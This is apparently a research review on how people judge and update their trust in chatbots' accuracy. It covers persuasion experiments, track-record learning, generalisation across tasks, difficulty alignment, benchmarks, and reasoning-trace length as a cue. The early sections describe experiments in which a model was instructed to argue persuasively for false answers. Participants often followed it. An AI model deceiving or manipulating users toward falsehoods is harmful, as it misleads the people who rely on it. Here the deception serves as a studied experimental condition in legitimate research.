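- **Experiment 1** gave 123 students the correct answer after each conversation. The final question was one on which they had little confidence, and the model argued for the truth about half the time.
- **Experiment 2** repeated this with 128 students but without feedback.
- **Experiment 3** assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not. Some of them saw only a one-line hint stating the model's answer. The final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the model always argued for a falsehood.
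- **Experiment 4** gave everyone feedback and compared the model with human advisers, who were other participants under the same instructions to persuade. The final question was one of the participant's more confident answers, right or wrong. The analysis covers 263 adults who received advice.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Helpful (4 of 4 right) | Mixed (2 of 4 right) | Unhelpful (0 of 4 right) |
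|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed a model with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but the record had no detectable effect without feedback. The apparent preference for the unhelpful model in Experiment 3 (48% versus 38%) could easily be due to chance.

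In the last conversation of Experiment 3, the model was wrong, and participants started with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%. Two-thirds of those who had seen the helpful model proved right four times gave up their answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same conversations without feedback. Learning from a track record can therefore increase overreliance when a usually accurate model is wrong.

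#### Why participants without feedback learned so little

These participants did worse than those in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, probably because the design prevented them from using agreement as a clue to accuracy. Every model agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. The helpful model agreed with two right answers and corrected two wrong ones, while the unhelpful model agreed with two wrong answers and disagreed with two right ones. The researchers had chosen answers in which participants were highly confident, whether right or wrong, so someone who judged the models against their own expectations would have seen much the same record from both.

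The experiments therefore show that participants did not recognize the unhelpful model from conversation alone. They don't show that people can never learn a model's accuracy without feedback. The questions were unusually misleading, and 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On subjects where people's confident beliefs are mostly right, they would have more reason to distrust a model that kept contradicting them.

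Participants noticed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the helpful model persuaded them in 83% of disagreements and the unhelpful model in 53%. They also rated the helpful model as wrong less often than the unhelpful one. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, expectation-based updating is weaker in these conversations than the Bovens and Hartmann model implies.

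Even with feedback, participants could not tell why a model kept being wrong. After Experiment 1, they rated accidental error and deliberate deception about equally likely to explain the unhelpful model's false statements, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. Counting a model's errors does not show whether it is incompetent or dishonest, and the two problems require different precautions.

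#### Comparisons with hints and human advisers

Conversation made the model much more persuasive. In Experiment 3, participants adopted its answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint. But a good record also made hints more persuasive, raising adoption from 6% to 25% when participants received feedback. In terms of odds, the record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. Participants may simply have learned whether the model's answers tended to be right or wrong, without developing personal trust by talking to it. The record had a larger effect in conversation on a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

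In Experiment 4, the model persuaded people more often than human advisers did (83% versus 65% across all five conversations). A helpful record also made more difference for the model, raising its success in the last conversation from 55% to 90%. The human advisers' increase from 45% to 51% was not statistically significant.

One possible explanation is that people expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person. Another is that the human advisers were amateurs who had to defend answers they might not understand. When arguing for the truth, the human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. Participants noticed that helpful human advisers were seldom wrong but did not rate them as more reliable, which fits the second explanation. Comparing the model with human experts might give a different result.

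#### How far the results apply

Participants in the experiments had only five short conversations with an adviser, all in one sitting. Those in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. Regular users may have hundreds of conversations with a chatbot over months, and more reason to care about the answers.

The model's errors were also deliberate, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually errs by accident and may argue for a wrong answer more or less convincingly than a model told to persuade. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and students in the first two experiments got only 49% right. A model that is wrong every time, or half the time, is also easier to recognise from feedback than one that is wrong once in twenty answers.

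### How many answers a user would have to check

Suppose that a user checks every answer and keeps a perfect count. The Beta-binomial rule describes how such a user should learn. It treats the user's initial trust as if it came from an earlier record of $\alpha$ right answers and $\beta$ wrong ones. After $s$ further right answers and $f$ wrong ones, the estimated accuracy is

$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + s + f}$$

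The rule is named after the beta distribution, which represents the user's uncertainty about the model's accuracy, and the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of right answers. *Learned Insignificance of Credibility Signs* uses beta distributions in a similar way to simulate agents who learn how honest others are.

For example, a prior equivalent to 8 successes and 2 failures gives an initial estimate of 80%. After five errors in a row, the estimate falls to 8/15, or 53%. It would fall less if the prior represented more observations. Starting from the same 80%, five errors would lower the estimate to 76% with a prior of 80 successes and 20 failures, and to 40% with a prior of 4 successes and 1 failure.

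This makes one of the more alarming results of Jones and colleagues less strange. In Experiment 1, 61% of participants followed a model they had just seen fail four times. Someone who began with a prior of 8 successes and 2 failures would still estimate its accuracy at 57%. On a question with two options, a person with no opinion should follow a source they think is 57% accurate. Participants had little confidence in their original answers to the final question, and many may have brought trust with them from using other chatbots. However, the experiment did not measure their priors, so it can't show whether they were updating sensibly or ignoring the evidence.

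A harder problem for users is that good models seldom make mistakes. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance. A perfect record over 20 answers therefore favours the better model by only about three to one, even though the other model makes twice as many errors.

A standard sample-size calculation shows how long the record would need to be. Suppose that a user wants to know whether a model's accuracy differs from a benchmark of $p_0 = 90\%$, and its true accuracy is $p_1 = 95\%$. The user accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one. The required number of checked answers is approximately

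$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.588 + 0.183}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 240$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Someone who checked three answers a day would need 80 days. If neither model's accuracy were known in advance, telling a 90% accurate model from a 95% accurate one would take about 435 checked answers from each. Telling a 99% accurate model from a benchmark of 98% would take about 1,300 checked answers.

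The calculation assumes that the questions are similarly difficult and that the model stays the same. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. A user's record of GPT-4.5's accuracy would have become partly obsolete at the same time.

Most users also check only some of the answers. If they check those that sound odd, what they expect affects which errors they find. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, but only three of the wrong ones sound odd enough to check. A user who counts every unchecked answer as right will credit the model with 97% accuracy instead of 90%. Checking a random sample would avoid this bias, but users would have to spend time on answers that seem fine.

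### Whether visible errors put people off

Users might also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good model after seeing it fail. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to trust a computer less than its accuracy warrants, particularly after a visible error. Jones and colleagues cite Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) as evidence for it. They also cite Logg and colleagues (2019), who described the reverse, algorithm appreciation, in which people trust computers too much.

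The new experiments give little sign of aversion. People trusted the model from the start. In Experiment 4, it persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Even with two visible errors in four conversations, 55% of participants still followed the model in the last conversation, compared with 45% for a human with the same record.

Errors seemed to reduce participants' trust in the model more than their trust in human advisers. In the mixed condition, the model persuaded participants who disagreed with it 74% of the time in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while the rate for human advisers fell from 50% to 45%. This resembles algorithm aversion, but participants also trusted the model more to begin with. The drop was reasonable too, because an adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no more accurate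 than guessing.

None of the four experiments tested a model that is usually right and occasionally wrong, the case where aversion would do the most harm. Under the Beta-binomial rule, a user with the prior of 8 successes and 2 failures who sees 19 right answers and one error should raise their estimate from 80% to 90%. If they remember only the error, they will lower it to 73%.

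## Whether success on one task predicts success on another

A model's past accuracy shows how well it does on questions like those already checked. But people keep asking chatbots new questions, so they have to guess from past answers whether the model can handle the next one.

Listeners use success on one task to predict success on another, both with language models and with other people. This works with people because human skills cluster. People learn related things together, in a course or a job, and usually learn the simple parts of a subject before the hard ones. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly add fractions, although a listener can't tell much from this about their knowledge of Japanese literature. A listener can therefore tell roughly what a person is expert in from a few answers. A language model learns from text on all subjects together, so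 its skills may cluster differently or not at all.

### Judging a person's knowledge from a few words

*How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people recognise knowledge in others. One hundred people described pictures from categories such as classic rock, basketball and *The Lord of the Rings*, and answered 30 multiple-choice questions on each category. Another 160 people read descriptions by two of these writers and picked the one they thought had scored higher on the questions.

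Evaluators picked the higher-scoring writer 65% of the time after reading one description from each writer, and 74% after reading twelve. These results are stronger than they seem, because 30 questions measure knowledge imperfectly. The researchers estimated that even someone who knew both writers' scores on half the questions could predict the higher scorer on the other half only 79% of the time.

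The most useful cue was specific detail, such as the name of the person in the picture. Writers who got more than 90% of the questions right made 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those who got less than half right. Evaluators tended to choose whoever gave more detail. Only knowledgeable evaluators marked writers down for false details, such as the claim that Stephen King wrote *Jurassic Park*. Evaluators who knew little about the subject tended to credit false details as well as true ones.

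Treating detail as a sign of knowledge worked because only about 14% of the specific statements were false. The researchers had told writers to describe a picture in general terms if they didn't recognise it, and many people would do this without being told. A language model often gives specific details whether or not they are right. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Detail is therefore a poorer guide to what a model knows, and readers who are new to the subject are the least likely to notice when the details are wrong.

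### How people generalise from a model's answers

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. A person starts with a prior belief $b(x \mid f)$, the probability they give to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly. After seeing how the model answers another question, $x'$, they form a posterior belief $b(x \mid x', f)$. The researchers call the rule for this update the human generalization function.

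People's beliefs affect what they use the model for. Someone might use it whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, or demand 99% if an error would be dangerous. The model's accuracy in use is then

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of its work made up of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A conventional test gives every model the same questions. Here the mix depends on the model, so a model that knows more can have lower accuracy in use.

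Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. Suppose a user has 60 arithmetic questions and 20 on each kind of calculus. If the user realises that the weaker model can only do arithmetic, they will ask it only the arithmetic questions and get 60 right answers. If they see the stronger model solve a multivariable problem and conclude that it can do all mathematics, they will ask it all 100 questions and get 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones.

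The stronger model's accuracy in use is 80%, compared with 100% for the weaker one, but it also gives 20 more right answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful. The stronger model is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

#### What the survey found

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise by collecting 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions from 79 tasks. The tasks came from two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

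For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that seemed likely to change it. They then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on the survey, and it could predict whether people would change their estimate with an AUC of 0.81. Its predictions suggest that people react more to errors than to successes. Averaged over random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate and a 32% chance that a right answer would.

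The researchers then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to score eight models. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the estimated belief that the model would be right, the score for one question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

The researchers averaged this over many questions and rescaled it so that a perfect score is 1. A higher $\alpha$ gives errors more weight and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The table shows the scores of four of the eight models.

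| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at 50% and the worst at 99%, but the differences at 99% are very small. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on wrong answers, so it is close to the average of $1-b$ over the questions the model got wrong. By this approximation, people gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The score also evaluates beliefs, and nobody in the survey had to decide whether to use a model. A person who required 99% certainty would not have used either model with a belief near 60%.

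The evidence that better models do worse when mistakes are costly is therefore weaker than the ranking suggests. Individual cases are stronger evidence of the underlying problem. For instance, Llama-2 (70B) correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, which raised people's expectations for an almost identical puzzle, but it got that puzzle wrong.

All eight models are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a replication with current ones. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but it is unknown whether people would be better at predicting the mistakes that remain.

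### Beliefs carried over to the next task

Survey participants saw one answer at a time, but a chatbot's user may correct an essay and then plan a trip in the same conversation. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) followed 240 people through three tasks in varying order, with 7,200 trials in total. The assistant's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a day's travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures.

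Each task had ten trials, and in each one participants either answered the question themselves or delegated it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time. This gave them the feedback that the previous section showed to be important and that ordinary users often lack.

Participants' beliefs partly carried over from one task to the next. When a participant's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief on the next was 3.0 points higher in the main statistical model and 4.3 points higher in a simpler regression. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

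Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. The same company built the whole chatbot, so a user who finds it good at one task has some reason to expect it to be good at others. In this experiment, though, carryover moved beliefs in the wrong direction. Participants could not have known it, but each of them met every accuracy level once, so the next task had an average accuracy of 45% after the 90% task and 75% after the 30% task.

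The effect on behaviour was probably modest. People delegated more when they believed the assistant was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves. By the researchers' estimates, a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher would raise the odds of delegating by about 5% to 8%. Carryover matters more after a very good or very bad experience. If someone's belief at the end of a task were 60 points higher, their next starting belief would be 18 to 26 points higher, and their odds of delegating would rise by roughly a third to a half.

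#### Slow updating within a task

Within each task, people updated their beliefs in the right direction but too little. Biswas and colleagues compared these updates with the Beta-binomial rule, which treats initial trust as a number of imagined earlier answers. To estimate this number, they asked participants before each task how their belief would change if the next answer were right and how it would change if it were wrong. Actual changes were about half as large as the rule required.

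If someone's initial belief of 80% is worth ten earlier answers, for example, the rule lowers it to 73% after one error, but a typical participant would stop at about 76%. The benchmark came from people's own predictions, so they may also have exaggerated how strongly they would react. Either way, a user who carries too much trust from one task to another will be slow to lose it.

### Whether models find hard what people find hard

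Even within one subject, a user needs to know which questions a model can handle. Difficulty is a good guide with people, because someone who can do long division can usually do short division. It would also be a convenient guide with models, since users can often tell how hard a question is before asking it.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers scored difficulty from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail.

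Models got fewer answers right as difficulty rose, but in most areas they were not reliable even on the easiest questions. One exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, with little change on easy ones.

People who checked the answers didn't make up for this. The only tasks on which they rarely accepted wrong answers were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Zhou and colleagues later collected examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes, and the models are now old.

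#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies find a relationship that varies from weak to fairly strong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used word puzzles that 10,000 people each had tried in the *New York Times* game Spelling Bee. The rank correlation between human difficulty and how often a model failed was between 0.28 and 0.30 for four Qwen models of different sizes, and slightly above 0.4 for Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that people and the model found the items hard in exactly the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated.)

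*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models with students on medical, English and SAT exam questions. The models' ratings of each question's difficulty had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the students' results. The difficulty implied by the models' errors matched the students' results even less well. This is partly expected, because models that get nearly everything right make too few errors to rank the questions by difficulty.

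van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, provide a more current test. Their 200 Dutch puzzles each give three clues to different meanings of one word. For instance, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to *advocaat*. Three people attempted every puzzle, and the table compares their success with that of GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, at its highest reasoning setting.

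| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| 1 of 3 | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

For both models, the odds of a right answer were about eight times higher on the puzzles that every person solved than on those that no one solved. The newer model was much better overall, but its errors matched how hard people found the puzzles about as closely as the older model's did.

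GPT-5.6 Sol still got some easy puzzles wrong. About half of its errors were on the 43 puzzles that no one solved, but about one in eight were on puzzles that all three people had solved. A user who checked only the answers to hard puzzles would miss the errors on easy ones.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark short written answers, found that models did not do reliably worse on questions where human markers disagreed more. Markers may disagree because the marking instructions are vague, while a model may fail for a different reason, such as a child's unusual spelling.

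### Whether users read too much into easy mistakes

Difficulty also affects how much people learn from an error. Exam designers often use the Rasch model, in which a person of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $\beta$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Suppose an expert has an ability of 2 and a novice an ability of −1. On an easy question (difficulty −1), the expert is right 95% of the time and the novice 50%. On a hard question (difficulty 2), the figures are 50% and 5%. The novice is therefore ten times as likely as the expert to get the easy question wrong, but only about twice as likely to get the hard one wrong, so listeners are right to be more suspicious of someone who fails at something easy.

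This reasoning goes wrong if the speaker's accuracy doesn't depend on how hard people find a task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found this with ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. The model got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on harder problems, though the drop they expected was about half as steep as the one they expected for a person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it got an easy problem wrong than after it got a hard one wrong.

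A further experiment tested whether practice corrects the mistake. People answered 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of each set correctly. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy set and the AI for the hard one. Participants made 60 choices with feedback before settling on a policy. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything and 55% found the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% found the best policy.

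Using the AI for everything would yield about 13.2 right answers in 20 on average, compared with 14.4 for the best policy, so the mistake would lose only about 1.2 answers. Still, presenting an AI as human-like seems to encourage people to apply what they know about human skills, even when the feedback contradicts it.

Mistakes that seem strange can also drive people away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents wrong answers from Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot. The answers were equally useless, but some were further from the question. For example, someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it or, more strangely, on baby food. Among those who saw the more reasonable errors, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger errors. Dewey's answers were mostly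 very useful, so the stranger errors gave a misleading impression.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but did not find one. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

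The experiments may conflict because they showed participants different numbers of results. Participants in the mathematics experiment updated their beliefs after a single result, when the task's difficulty was one of the few things they knew. Those in the diagram experiment saw ten results and a summary of the error rate. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to learn. Difficulty could still have a small effect, since people's general expectations of AI fell more after failures on easy tasks.

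Bids fell only from $0.27 with one failure to $0.21 with five. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would have lowered their bid from $0.45 to $0.25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted their own skill. The weak response is consistent with the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured.

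### Benchmarks as a shared record

Users could avoid much of this guesswork by consulting benchmarks, which pool far more checked answers than one person could collect. A user would need about 240 checked answers to tell 95% accuracy from a fixed standard of 90%, as calculated in the previous section. Many published tests are larger than that, and their results can be broken down by subject. However, a benchmark result can serve as a record of a model's expertise only if it comes from the same model, used in the same way, on similar questions.

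A model's name is not enough to predict how well it will perform, because performance can also depend on the reasoning setting. In van Noord and Voors's test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% at its highest reasoning setting and 69.9% with reasoning turned off. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning, so a user who knows the version but not the setting could be badly misled. The test had only 200 puzzles, so each score is uncertain by several percentage points in either direction.

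Success can also depend on how a task is worded. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the user types the sum without words. Newer models are generally less sensitive to wording, but *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that small variations in the instructions still caused errors. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on the ordinary measure but 88.0% on one that tested whether it still succeeded when the instructions varied. Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. The two models were 13 points apart on the ordinary measure and 48 points apart on the second, so the ordinary measure greatly understated the difference a user might notice.

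A model can also give different results when the same test is repeated. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of models as tools for medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. It also cites a re-evaluation in which single runs ranked at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs 83% of the time. Repeated runs would make published scores more useful to someone who plans to ask a question only once.

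The hardest requirement to meet is that the benchmark's questions resemble the user's own. Vafa and colleagues point out that a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails may find no benchmark for that job. The owner would then have to generalise from the model's performance on other tasks, which the benchmark was supposed to make unnecessary.

A model can also score well on average but be weak in one area. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-maximum scores on multiple-choice questions, with errors concentrated in questions that required probability calculations or concerned changing scientific knowledge. This breakdown would help a genetics student more than the overall score because it shows which answers to check. Asking a second model might not catch the errors, since models from different companies gave the same wrong answers to the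 hardest questions.

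## Response delay and length of reasoning as signs of doubt

Listeners in Brennan and Williams's experiments trusted an answer less when it came after five seconds than when it came after one, because people often pause when they are searching their memory. Chatbots' answers are also delayed, but often for other reasons.

### What sets a model's timing

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's delay as the time to first token, which *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) defines as the interval between submitting a prompt and seeing the first token of the reply. For a model without a reasoning trace, this interval depends mainly on the network, how busy the server is and the length of the prompt, since the model has to process the whole prompt before it can begin replying. Someone who pastes in a long contract will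 wait longer than someone who asks for the capital of Switzerland, however certain the model is of either answer.

Once the reply has begun, the model does about the same amount of computation for every token, whether one candidate has a probability of 99% or twenty have 5% each. This process has no equivalent of a person's search for a half-remembered name. Some services speed up predictable text by having a smaller model draft several tokens for the larger one to check. The speed then depends on how easily the smaller model predicts the wording, which is a poor guide to whether a fact is right.

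In a reasoning model, difficulty can cause delay. The trace has no fixed length, because the model keeps generating until it produces a marker that ends the trace, so it can spend more tokens on a harder problem. The user then waits for roughly

$$T \approx T_{\text{server}} + T_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{n}{r}$$

where $T_{\text{server}}$ covers the network and the queue, $T_{\text{prompt}}$ is the time needed to process the prompt, $n$ is the number of tokens in the trace and $r$ is the number generated per second. At 50 tokens per second, a trace of 500 tokens takes 10 seconds and one of 1,000 tokens takes 20. If a busy server halves the speed, the shorter trace also takes 20 seconds, and a user with only a clock can't tell the difference.

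Such fluctuations are common enough to disrupt experiments. Tan and colleagues tried to give everyone in a group the same delay, but had to exclude 63 people whose typical delay was more than 20% longer than intended. The length of the reasoning trace is therefore a more promising cue than the delay.

### Whether wrong answers have longer traces

Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, tested this with data from people and reasoning models who had attempted the same problems. In the main task, H-ARC, they had to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid. Wang compared wrong and right attempts using Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

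$$d = \frac{\bar{\ell}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{right}}}{s}$$

Here $\ell$ is the logarithm of a person's time or of the number of tokens in a model's trace, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. A positive $d$ means wrong attempts were longer.

| Task | Reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (H-ARC) | 1.47 to 3.13 (four models) | −0.10 |
| Intuitive reasoning about short stories | 0.59 to 1.42 (six models) | 0.07 |
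| Relational reasoning | 0.82 to 1.96 (six models) | −0.31 |

The differences on the visual puzzles are very large. If the logarithms of the lengths follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 1.47 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.85, and a $d$ of 3.13 to about 0.99. The time a person took on the same puzzles was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

These figures probably exaggerate what length would reveal in ordinary use. The four models solved only 5% to 20% of the puzzles on which Wang could score them, so most of their right answers probably came from the easiest ones. Models write more on hard puzzles and fail them more often, so wrong traces would be longer on average even if length revealed nothing about how a particular attempt was going.

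#### Comparing attempts at the same puzzle

Wang therefore ran a second analysis that compared the lengths of right and wrong attempts at the same puzzle. Among people, successful attempts took about 27% longer than failed ones. Some people gave up early. The fastest quarter of wrong attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Giving up early made wrong attempts shorter, while puzzle difficulty made them longer, which is why the overall human difference was close to zero.

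The models showed the reverse, with failed traces about 26% longer than successful ones on the same puzzle. Puzzle difficulty had a much larger effect on length. By the same analysis, traces would be about 3.4 times as long on a puzzle that every model failed as on one that every model solved. In a joint analysis of 5,728 attempts, the ratio of time on right attempts to time on wrong ones was about half as large for models as for people (a difference in log ratio of −0.66, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

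Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so comparing the models can't show that any one of them writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same puzzle.

On the relational task, in which participants chose between two answers about how things were related, the result depended on the analysis. When Wang analysed the models alone, their reasoning traces were longer for right answers than for wrong ones on the same problem, just as people took longer over right answers. When Wang analysed models and people together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' traces were shorter for right answers. The second analysis estimates each problem's baseline mostly from human times, because it contains far more human attempts. Each model also made only five to eight errors, too few to show whether its traces are longer or shorter for right answers.

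#### Length as a warning in ordinary use

A long reasoning trace may mean that the question is hard or that this attempt has gone wrong. Either makes an error more likely, so the difference matters little to a user. A more useful test is how well trace length predicts errors on varied questions that models mostly get right.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, compared the length of reasoning traces for right and wrong answers, using three recent open models and 4,000 questions on mathematics, trivia and academic subjects. In all four sets of questions, the median trace for wrong answers was longer, at between 1.33 and 4.79 times the median for right answers. But the two groups overlapped heavily. Length alone predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.69, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one about 69% of the time.

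Trace length is therefore roughly as informative as hesitation in the first section's worked example, where the AUC was 0.70. It also did about as well as several more complicated uncertainty measures that Braun and colleagues tested.

However, length is only useful as a sign of doubt to someone who knows how long the model's reasoning usually is. The three models differed so much in their usual length on the trivia questions that the distribution of pooled lengths had two separate peaks. A trace that is long for one model may be short for another, just as a pause is a weaker sign of doubt in someone who usually talks slowly.

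Reasoning can also get longer without any change in the model's certainty, as Braun and colleagues showed in an artificial test. They had one model answer 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, after filling its trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting, and checked that its preferred answer stayed the same.

More reasoning can improve a model's results overall, even though it is still most often wrong on the questions it reasons about longest. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved far more of van Noord and Voors's word puzzles at its highest reasoning setting than with reasoning turned off. People who know only that reasoning helps may take a long wait as a good sign.

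### What "wait" and "hmm" predict

Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "Wait, but actually" and "Hmm". These phrases look like the hesitations of someone thinking aloud, so they might show doubt more directly than length does.

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely several models were to begin a new paragraph of the trace with a given word. In R1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% in traces that led to a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that led to a right one. The table compares three other words in R1-32B and in QwQ-32B, a model of the same size with different training.

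| First word of paragraph | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

In both models, "Alternatively" suggested an error and "Therefore" suggested a right answer, but "The" suggested an error in one model and a right answer in the other. The words that predicted errors changed little between versions of R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but varied more with how developers had trained the model. A user who learned to interpret one company's reasoning traces might therefore misread another's.

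Other studies also find more signs of difficulty in wrong traces. In *Know When to Stop* (2026), Lee, Dai and colleagues report that phrases abandoning an approach, such as "let me try another way", were 4.1 to 4.3 times more common in wrong traces. They also analysed 960 traces from a small model on competition mathematics and found that accuracy fell steadily as traces grew longer. Wrong traces also recomputed the same numbers and contradicted themselves more often than correct traces of similar length. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that wrong responses contained more hesitation words and other linguistic markers, and that shorter responses from reasoning models were more often correct.

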